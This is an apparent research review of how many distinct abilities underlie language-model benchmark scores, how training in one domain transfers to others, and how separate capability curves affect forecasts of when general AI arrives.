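Another approach is to hide some scores, predict them with one dimension, then two, then three, and keep the number of dimensions that gives the best predictions. Akaike's information criterion uses all the scores. It adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the formula fits, and the analyst picks the number of dimensions with the lowest total.

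None of these rules counts all the abilities that exist. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* treats the number of significant components as a lower bound. An ability cannot appear in the table if no benchmark tests it or if all the models have it to the same degree. Scores from ten models can show at most nine dimensions, however many abilities there are.

### One large dimension

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its database. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't assume that scores on two benchmarks have a linear relationship. Epoch also compared pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, with pairs from different categories. The medians were 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch's page is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group. If the higher figure belongs to pairs in the same category, as one would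 expect, a model's rank on a maths test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a PCA on the scores behind the ECI and found that the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles a plain average. Among the main benchmarks, the weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and he filled in missing scores using the five nearest neighbours in the data. Filling them in this way may make the data look simpler than they are, because it can give an unusual model ordinary scores where its own are missing.

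In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a larger general factor in a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explains at least 58% of the variation in each.

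They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the image version of one test, a set of pattern puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Scores on the image version correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had results on both. Samples this small can't establish a second dimension, but the results suggest that a table of scores can have a single factor because it lacks tests of a certain kind.

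*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. They expected to find several abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit with scores from 591 open models. The scores did fit a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation, plus one other factor that mixed reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

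The most extreme figure comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), where one component accounts for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The score table seems to have models as columns and tasks as rows. If so, the component shows that the same tasks are hard for these models, but not that a model that is good at one task is good at the others.

### How the range of models changes the correlations

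These correlations depend heavily on which models are in the table. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve over time. A model's score on each is the sum of a time trend, which varies across the models with standard deviation $s$, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the skills is then

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2+1}$$

If the models span many years, $s$ might be 3, and the skills correlate at 0.9. If they all come from the past few months, $s$ might be 0.5, and the correlation drops to 0.2. With 15 such skills, the first component would account for 91% of the variation in the first case and 25% in the second, although nothing about the skills has changed. Unrelated skills would produce Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 if $s$ were about 1.6.

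Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its time-horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that rankings can differ from one benchmark to another.

Comparing only models of the same age can hide a real general ability, because the formula is the same if we replace the time trend with that ability. Models released in the same month would have nearly equal amounts of it, so most of the differences between their scores would be noise, and the correlations would be low even if the single-ability view were correct. Low correlations among these models are evidence of separate abilities only if measurement noise is too small to explain them.

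Kearns controlled for one likely source of a shared trend, the number of parameters in each model. The data covered 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted every score from model size and correlated the prediction errors instead, which lowered the average to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The rest could come from general ability or from something else that differs between models, such as the quantity and quality of their training data.

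### The smaller dimensions

In Burnham's analysis, the second component was only borderline significant, meaning it was about as large as its counterpart in random tables. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), including simulated office work and operating a computer. It had negative weights on two visual tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham first described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps maths. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

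That pattern is stronger evidence that the component is real than its size is, because random noise would be unlikely to sort models by company. But the component is small enough that Burnham still calls general capability plus noise a pretty good approximation.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also finds two dimensions, using a larger table and a different rule. The table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with many scores missing. The rule was to choose the number of dimensions that best predicted known scores that had been hidden, which was two. Of the 133 benchmarks, 131 correlated positively with the first dimension.

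Other analyses find more dimensions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their data covered only 29 models, the newest from January 2023, and Kearns notes that the factors fit the data less well than social science usually requires. The factors also overlapped, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

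Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, chose four skills to model the scores of 285 open models on 12 benchmarks. Akaike's criterion improved sharply from one dimension to three and levelled off after four. To give each skill a meaning, they tied it to a benchmark that they assumed depends on that skill alone: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning.

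In their formula, a model's level of skill $k$ depends on its family (such as Llama 3), its number of parameters $s$ and the amount of training text $t$:

$$\theta_k = \alpha_{\text{family},k} + \beta_{1k}\log s + \beta_{2k}\log t + \beta_{3k}\log s\,\log t$$

The $\beta$ values are the same for all families but differ between skills, so extra parameters can, for example, help mathematics more than instruction following. Cai and colleagues conclude that skill-specific patterns describe the data better than a single scaling law. But the skills are far from independent, since families that start high on logical and linguistic reasoning also tend to start high on mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5.

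*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count, with eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They include long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The researchers chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together cover 85% of the variation. Noise alone can produce eigenvalues up to 3.4 in a table of this shape, so parallel analysis might well have kept fewer factors. At least one factor, "social and ethical judgment", looks weak, because no task has a loading above 0.38 on it.

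Maimon and colleagues defend the eight factors with stability tests. When they removed 30% of the models at random, every factor reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. This is only limited evidence that the factors are not chance patterns, because each test kept 70% of the same models, and many chance patterns in the full table would also reappear.

Maimon and colleagues also compared factor analysis with PCA on the same table. Beyond the first component, the two methods produced largely different dimensions. For 13 models, they checked the results against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The average of the factor scores correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.73, and the average of the PCA scores at 0.28. A plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86, which they attribute to a small set of tasks that happen to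 match what Arena users reward.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Hidden scores | 2 |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 34 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Cai and colleagues | 285 | 12 | Akaike's criterion | 4 |
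| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | 8 |

The counts conflict less than they appear to, because a count gives large and small dimensions the same weight. With 4,395 models, noise should produce eigenvalues no higher than about 1.1, so Kearns could detect dimensions too small to show up in a table of 60 models. In a standard factor analysis of those five dimensions, the largest still accounted for 72% of the shared variation and the next for 16%.

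Even the dominance of the first factor can depend on the method. Kearns stretched the scores near the floor and ceiling, which turns S-curves into straight lines, and added model size to the analysis. The large factor was then replaced by two of similar size, at 41% and 36%, and a smaller one at 14%. Kearns presents this as removing a factor that had really been measuring model size. But the stretched scores gave almost the same result without model size (41%, 37% and 14%), so the stretching seems to have caused the change.

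*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses single questions and finds that those depending on the same factor tend to come from the same benchmark. Each benchmark may test its own ability, or its questions may just share a format and style. If they only share a format and style, the extra dimensions matter little for forecasting AGI. The analysis also couldn't separate the top five models on each factor, because all their margins of error included first place and many spanned dozens or even hundreds of ranks.

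### Predicting a task from other tasks

A stricter test of these dimensions is whether they predict performance on a task that was not used to find them. Ruan and colleagues (2024) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used existing public models instead of training the series of differently sized models that an ordinary scaling law requires.

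As Kearns describes the method, it starts with a PCA of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues kept three components, which covered 97% of the variation, with about 80% in the first alone. A model's three component scores form a list of capabilities, $s_m$. Two formulas link it to training compute, $C_m$, and to the score on some other task $b$:

$$s_m \approx t_f \log C_m + v_f, \qquad \text{score}(m,b) \approx \sigma(\beta_b \cdot s_m + \alpha_b)$$

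Each model family has its own values of $t_f$ and $v_f$, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. The weights $\beta_b$ measure how much the task depends on each capability. Researchers can estimate these weights from weaker models, then use them to predict a stronger model's performance on the task from its scores on the original benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues report that the method predicted how well GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents, using only simpler, non-agentic tests. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed smooth S-curves that could be predicted from small models alone. This is good evidence that benchmark scores have few dimensions, since performance on a task that looked new depended mostly on abilities that ordinary benchmarks had already measured. Cai and colleagues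 object that the method needs too many separate coefficients, which makes it hard to interpret, and that it fits and predicts poorly.

Kearns compared observational scaling laws with a hybrid method that uses factor analysis instead of PCA and lets model size influence the factors. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns found the dimensions from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of the scores to learn how the remaining task depended on those dimensions, and then predicted the strongest 20%.

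| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Hybrid with factor analysis | 1.16 |

The hybrid was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, which could easily be luck, and the difference in average error was not statistically significant. About 70% of that difference came from a single task, which involved working out when a person was free during the day. More importantly, both methods had less than half the error of predictions based on model size. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a lot of information about performance on a new task that model size does not. However, all 19 tasks came from the same collection, so this doesn't show that such scores would predict performance on something as different as a month of office work.

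### Four abilities, with people in the table

The tables above contain only AI models, and adding people makes a single dimension much harder to defend. On a single scale, the same benchmark has to be harder for everybody. Graduates in science and technical subjects score 98% on ARC-AGI, while highly skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, doing well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI.

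In September 2026, researchers rebuilt Alexander Barry's Bayesian version of the ECI and used multidimensional item response theory to extend it to four abilities. Their test-takers included nine groups of people, ranging from average people to committees of experts, and they counted each AI model separately at every level of reasoning effort. They required the loadings on all four abilities to be positive, so that more of an ability could never lower a score. They also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, so that a strength can't make up for a weakness, but the calculation did not converge.

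The researchers' main difficulty was missing data. Only 6% of the table's cells contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted the scores equally well, so when the researchers repeated the calculation from different starting points, the runs split between two sets of abilities.

They dealt with this by adding two assumptions, or priors. One was a strict ordering of people, in which an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The other was a mild expectation that each new release in a series, such as Claude Opus, improves on the one before, and improves more if the gap between releases is longer. The data could override the second assumption but not the first. With both in place, all ten runs found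 the same four abilities:

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it most clearly |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a visual physics test |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science subsets, FrontierMath, and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) and GBAEval |
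| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests |

The researchers measured predictive accuracy by estimating how well each version would predict each score if that score were missing. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities each version gave to the true scores, so an advantage of one unit means the better version gave the scores as a whole 2.7 times the probability.

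| Version | Units behind the final version |
|---|---|
| One ability | 1,000 ± 33 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 191 ± 14 |
| Four abilities, ordering of people only | 109 ± 17 |
| Four abilities, neither assumption | 107 ± 18 |

Roughly nine tenths of the gain over a single ability did not depend on either assumption. The ordering of people did not improve prediction on its own.

Most of the gain must come from differences among AI models, not from the difficulty of fitting people and models on a single scale. People supplied only about 50 of the scores, and each of those would have to be about 500 million times as probable under the four-ability version to account for the whole gain. The gain is therefore the strongest statistical evidence that one number leaves out something real. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly four abilities, because the published comparison does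 not include versions with two or five.

The fourth ability is also suspect. Nobody had run its eight most typical benchmarks on a model released after about mid-2024, and the older models already scored around 90% on most of them. The best current models have a position on this scale only because of the assumption that new releases improve on old ones. This apparent ability may just reflect which tests were popular before 2024, and running the old tests on new models would help settle whether it does.

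The other three scales rank people and models in very different orders. On scientific knowledge, the leading models rank above every group of people, including committees of experts. The researchers are wary of this result because the tests reward broad recall more than scientific work. Experts with doctorates in the field scored 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP, while the best model scored 81%. On fluid intelligence, every group except average people ranks above the best models.

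That comparison with average people comes from six of the ten runs. The other four produced the same abilities and fitted the scores equally well, but they placed people differently. Averaged over the nine groups, people were 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence, which was enough to put average people above the leading models. The four runs also moved 18 small or old models on the agentic scale. The disagreement changes the forecast dates for AI overtaking people by anything from a few months to years. The runs disagree mainly because so few people have taken the agentic tests, and the best remedy would be to test more people.

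## Why scores on different tasks rise together

A single dimension accounts for much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. This is consistent with both of the possibilities Burnham describes. In the "deep" world, models share an ability that improves their work on everything, while in the "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at the same time.

To see why, let $e_j$ be the effort that a developer puts into domain $j$ between one model and the next, and let $T_{ij}$ be the gain in domain $i$ from one unit of effort in domain $j$. The total gain in domain $i$ is

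$$\Delta_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,e_j$$

With two domains, mathematics and coding, every $T_{ij}$ in a deep world might be 5, so a unit of effort in either domain adds 5 points to both scores. In a contingent world, a unit of effort might add 10 points in its own domain and none in the other. In either world, a developer that puts one unit into each domain gains 10 points in both. If all developers spread their effort evenly, the scores will be perfectly correlated in both worlds, and collecting more scores won't show which world we are in.

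One unit of effort spent only on mathematics adds 5 points to each score in the deep world, but in the contingent world it adds 10 points to mathematics and none to coding. Researchers can therefore tell the two worlds apart by training a model in one domain and testing it in the others. $T_{ij}$ can also be negative if training in one domain lowers scores in another, a result neither world predicts in its pure form.

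Most of these experiments start from a model already pretrained on a great deal of text about many domains. If training on maths then improves its coding, the model may have become better at reasoning in general, or the training may have drawn out coding skills it already had.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on maths problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate worked solutions by a larger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it got a reward for each correct final answer. They then tested it on mathematics and on eight benchmarks from other areas, including these:

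| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

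Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all eight scores outside mathematics, which looks like strong evidence for a deep world. Imitation improved two of those scores and lowered the other six.

The largest gain is doubtful, though. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same base model and maths problems from the same collection. Their untrained model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, not 10.7%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 66.1%. The two teams report similar scores for the trained model, so about 44 points of the original 55-point gain came from the lower score the first team recorded for the untrained model. Base models often ignore the requested answer format, and a strict marking program can then reject correct answers. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by averaging each benchmark's gain as a percentage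 of its starting score, so this one result accounts for nearly nine tenths of the transfer they report to other reasoning tasks.

In the rest of the repeat, Qwen again improved at programming (29.4% to 35.3%) and science (42.4% to 47.3%), but it got worse at using tools (30.9% to 22.7%) and following instructions (66.2% to 59.6%). After the same training, the scores of Google's Gemma-3-12B changed in the opposite direction on several tests, falling in science and planning and rising in tool use. But Gemma, which had already been through post-training, gained only 2 points on MATH500, a set of maths problems, so it had learned little that could transfer.

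Cheng, Huang and colleagues also suggest a mechanism. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, and grouped the answers by the strategy used. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Their theory therefore separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Training makes the model favour the strategies that worked on the practice problems, and this preference carries over to new tasks that look similar. Let $S$ be the strategies that training favours on a new task, $V$ the strategies that work there, and $\pi_0$ the untrained model's probabilities. After training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

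$$P = \frac{\pi_0(S\cap V)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose an untrained model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and maths training eliminates C while keeping A and B in the same proportion. If only B works on a new task, the model's chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. Maths training can therefore help a model with one task and make it fail at another without any change in general ability.

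This is a plausible middle position, in which scores rise together to the extent that tasks require the same strategies. The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't clearly contradict the theory, because 16 answers can easily miss a rare strategy.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

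The contrast between the two training methods led to the slogan that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. If the slogan were true, the amount of transfer would depend mainly on which method developers use.

In the repeat experiment, Qwen improved far more at competition maths through imitation than through reinforcement learning, scoring 63.0% on AIME 2024 after imitation and 33.1% after reinforcement learning. Imitation also lowered its scores on other tasks more, with programming falling from 29.4% to 18.8% and one science test from 42.2% to zero. The imitation-trained model is unlikely to have forgotten all its science. The researchers tested it with step-by-step reasoning switched on and cut off every answer on the science test at 4,096 tokens, so it may have run out of space before answering. At least some of the forgetting in these studies may be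 a change in how models answer.

Other researchers attribute imitation's poor generalisation to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that the examples are too restricted, and that imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning with better ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons gave the two methods unequal amounts of data. With an equal number of solutions, drawn from two kinds of source, imitation generalised better than reinforcement learning, but it generalised worse when the solutions covered too few methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the result depends on how the training is run and how capable the model is to begin with.

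The theory of Cheng, Huang and colleagues fits these findings. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, whereas imitation strengthens only those in the examples. A wide enough range of examples would remove much of the difference. So the slogan is too simple, and if a model fails to transfer what it learned from imitating a narrow set of solutions, that is weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

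### Domains that are rare in pretraining

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", which means working out what a program does without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on each domain separately and tested them on all six.

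Qwen's scores in mathematics, code and science improved readily after training in other domains. Its scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much less, and raising them mostly required training on problems from the same domain. The researchers think this is because Qwen's pretraining covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning can draw out skills the model already has. In their view, the model has fewer such skills in the other domains and has to learn new ones.

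That explanation is reasonable, but the difficulty of the tests could account for part of the pattern. Even within mathematics and code, training in other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on hard ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench, and scores hardly changed on the benchmarks where they started lowest.

One comparison of finished models shows how little training in one domain can help in another. Two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning focused on mathematics scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out who lives where from a list of clues. A model of the same size trained on all six domains scored 39%. The marking gave partial credit, so scores this close to zero may also mean that the models did not format their answers correctly.

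Some results for puzzles are more encouraging. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model post-trained only on puzzles. The share of very hard maths problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This fits the six-domain study, because mathematics is the domain where a pretrained model should have the most ability for further training to draw out. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites experiments that fit the study less well. Training on mathematics alone improved puzzle scores by 13% but lowered coding scores by 3%. Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered coding scores by 23%, and adding code to the training data prevented this drop.

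*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary conversation, which is further from mathematics. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts at a time. For maths prompts, a program checked the final answer. For chat prompts, the score came from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Benchmark | Before training | Maths training | Chat training |
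|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended answers) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on chat improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics. Tidier formatting doesn't fully explain the improvement, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% after either kind of training. Maths training also improved open-ended answers considerably, but chat training improved them more than twice as much.

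A single shared ability could explain why such different training had the same effect on mathematics and programming. Skills left over from pretraining could also explain it, and the speed of the improvement suggests this second explanation, since most of the gain in both needed only 1,000 prompts. The distinction matters for forecasting because developers can draw out an existing skill only once. Transfer that a base model shows in its first few hours of reinforcement learning may be much weaker in a leading model that has already had months of it.

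Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer to other tasks. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on only the more difficult maths problems, it scored higher on AIME 2024 than with unfiltered problems (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on the coding benchmark HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%).

### Transfer between agents' tasks

Agents give the clearest examples of negative transfer. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one simulated setting at a time and measured its success in all four. WebShop is an online shop, Sokoban a box-pushing puzzle, ALFWorld a household and SciWorld a laboratory. This table shows the results after the model had first imitated some examples from every setting except Sokoban:

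| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

The model improved greatly in each setting it trained in (bold) and got worse in all the others, even those with similar subject matter. SciWorld is like ALFWorld with more tools and longer tasks, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the model's SciWorld score more than training on box puzzles did.

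Liu and colleagues avoided some of the damage by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw during training, so that it had to pick out what mattered. Training in WebShop then raised success in ALFWorld from 21.9% to 25.8%, whereas ordinary training had lowered it to 17.0%. A small change in the training data can therefore change the sign of $T_{ij}$, so one experiment can't establish how separate two abilities are.

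Other studies find a similar mixture. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training in one environment usually improved performance in others. But training in BabyAI, a simple instruction-following game, cut success in WebShop from 28.6% to 10.3%, because the model stopped using the actions that WebShop accepts. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on broad categories of visual tasks transferred well, while training on geometry transferred least and hurt performance on some other tasks. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the largest transfer gains were between tasks with the same structure. For example, training a small model to haggle in a Craigslist simulation raised its score in another price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49.

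Better evidence for transfer between distant kinds of work comes from Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

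Careful habits like these would help in almost any job, so they are a good candidate for a shared ability. But the result comes from a single training run, and the model began by imitating a more capable one, Kimi K2.6. Some of the new habits may have come from Kimi's own training on code.

A later Surge AI experiment avoided that problem by using reinforcement learning alone. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks involve building complete systems over several hours, it went from one success in 20 to five in 20, although no training task was that long. On another benchmark, the model's median failed attempt before training passed 86% of the required checks, and the trained model was better at handling the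 last few. All six benchmarks test coding, so these gains could also occur in a contingent world. But they show that practice can improve an already strong coding model in ways that carry over to longer and differently organised work.

Together, the experiments rule out both worlds in their pure form. Training in one domain often improves performance in others and sometimes harms it. Gains carry over most reliably into domains that pretraining covered well and between tasks where the same habits help. But most of the models were small, and nobody outside the leading companies has run this kind of experiment on those companies' best models.

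### What domain-specific indices add

Finished commercial models provide indirect evidence, because companies put different amounts of effort into each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of its general index for software engineering and mathematics. The calculation keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index, and finds the capability value that best reproduces a model's scores on one domain's benchmarks. For example, a model that scores 62% on a maths benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1 performs on that benchmark like a model with a capability value of 160. If its general index value is 155, mathematics is one of its strengths. The comparison is with other AI models, so a high value doesn't mean that a model is good at mathematics by human standards.

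Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that, in most generations, Anthropic's models had been stronger in software engineering than their general scores implied. They had also been weaker in mathematics, but that gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores, closer than those of earlier models.

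If a single ability determined every score, gaps like these would be noise and would change direction from one release to the next. The lasting pattern, like the second component in Burnham's analysis, is evidence that developers can raise some abilities more than others. But the effect is modest. Claude Fable 5.1's software engineering score is three points above its general score, which is equivalent to about two months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The narrower maths gap fits either explanation, because Anthropic may have trained its models more on mathematics, or better general reasoning may have helped them catch up.

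These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering. Suppose that, between two generations of models 20 points apart on the general index, scores on a typical maths benchmark rise from 20% to 80% and scores on a typical coding benchmark rise from 40% to 60%. The general fit accounts for the faster rise in maths by giving that benchmark a steeper slope (about 0.14, compared with about 0.04 for coding), so both rises correspond to a gain of exactly 20 points. Epoch also gives each domain's index the same two anchor models as the general index, so every domain must show the same 20-point gain between those two models. The indices can still reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or one company's models moving ahead of the others.

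### What spending on specialised data shows

AI companies pay for practice tasks in many occupations, as described earlier. This is evidence against the extreme version of the deep world, in which training on mathematics would also teach tax law and nobody would need to buy tax problems, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the companies have found little transfer.

A company may keep buying training problems for each domain even when there is a lot of transfer between domains. Suppose it trains on 20 domains, and a unit of effort in one domain adds 10 points there and 1 point in each of the others. With a unit of effort in every domain, each score rises by 29 points, and 19 of these, about two thirds, come from the other domains. But if the company stopped buying tax problems, it would lose 10 points in tax law, so it will keep buying them if it has customers who are accountants.

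Diverse training may also produce transfer. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to generalise as widely as GPT-3's pretraining did, once it covers enough kinds of task. Results from *Gym-V* and from mixed training on maths, puzzles and code give this some support, though on a much smaller scale. A company that expected broad training to produce transfer would buy much the same environments as one that expected no transfer.

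The cost of teaching models each new domain would be more informative than total spending. Transfer is growing if models start each new domain already fairly good at it and need fewer practice tasks than they did for the last one, but not if the tenth profession costs as much to teach as the first. Companies could check this in their own records, but outsiders can't.

### A benchmark nobody has trained for

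Outsiders can't control what a company trains its models on, but they could look for a task that no company has trained for. In the notation above, $e_j$ would be zero for that task, so any improvement would have to come from work on other things. Burnham's unusual benchmark is based on this reasoning. Models' scores on it should follow their general capability in a deep world, but stay roughly flat in a contingent world, even as the models improve at coding and mathematics.

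Such a benchmark is hard to identify when training data is secret, because a task that seems strange to people may be ordinary to a model trained on millions of pages about it. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, in which a new benchmark attracts attention when the best models do badly on it. Tests of unusual skills that models turn out to have would tend to be forgotten, which would make abilities look more separate than they are. Once a benchmark becomes famous, developers also have a reason to train for it, which has already been a problem with ARC-AGI-3.

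Two partial versions of the test exist. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game that Epoch has not named. Models have improved at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that any developer trained for the game. On MirrorCode, where models build large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones.

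Both results count against a contingent world in which every task needs its own practice. But neither tests models on tasks very different from those they trained on, because puzzles in different games can require the same kind of search, and a program has much the same logic in a rare language as in a common one. Epoch AI is less sure how well training generalises to less similar tasks, such as work whose quality is hard to check.

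Burnham also suggests that gains in the ECI may come largely from models reasoning coherently over longer and longer stretches of text. This shared ability would be a common cause of rising scores, but a narrower one than general intelligence. It would help with long tasks of every kind but do little for short ones that models still get wrong, such as reading a clock. An unusual benchmark would therefore need both short and long problems. It would also have to avoid other obstacles, such as images that models see poorly, because these could lower scores even if abilities did transfer.

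## What several curves imply for when general intelligence arrives

Training in one domain improves performance in some other domains and leaves it unchanged or worse in others, so AI's abilities will probably keep improving at different rates. A forecaster needs a rule for combining several capability curves into one date for AGI, and the choice of rule can move that date by years.

Suppose AGI requires a human-level score of 100 in each of four skills. An AI system scores 120, 100, 80 and 60. The first three scores rise by 10 points a year and the last by 5. The average is now 90 and rises by 8.75 points a year, so it reaches 100 in about 1.1 years. By then the four scores are about 131, 111, 91 and 66, and the weakest skill still needs almost seven more years to reach human level.

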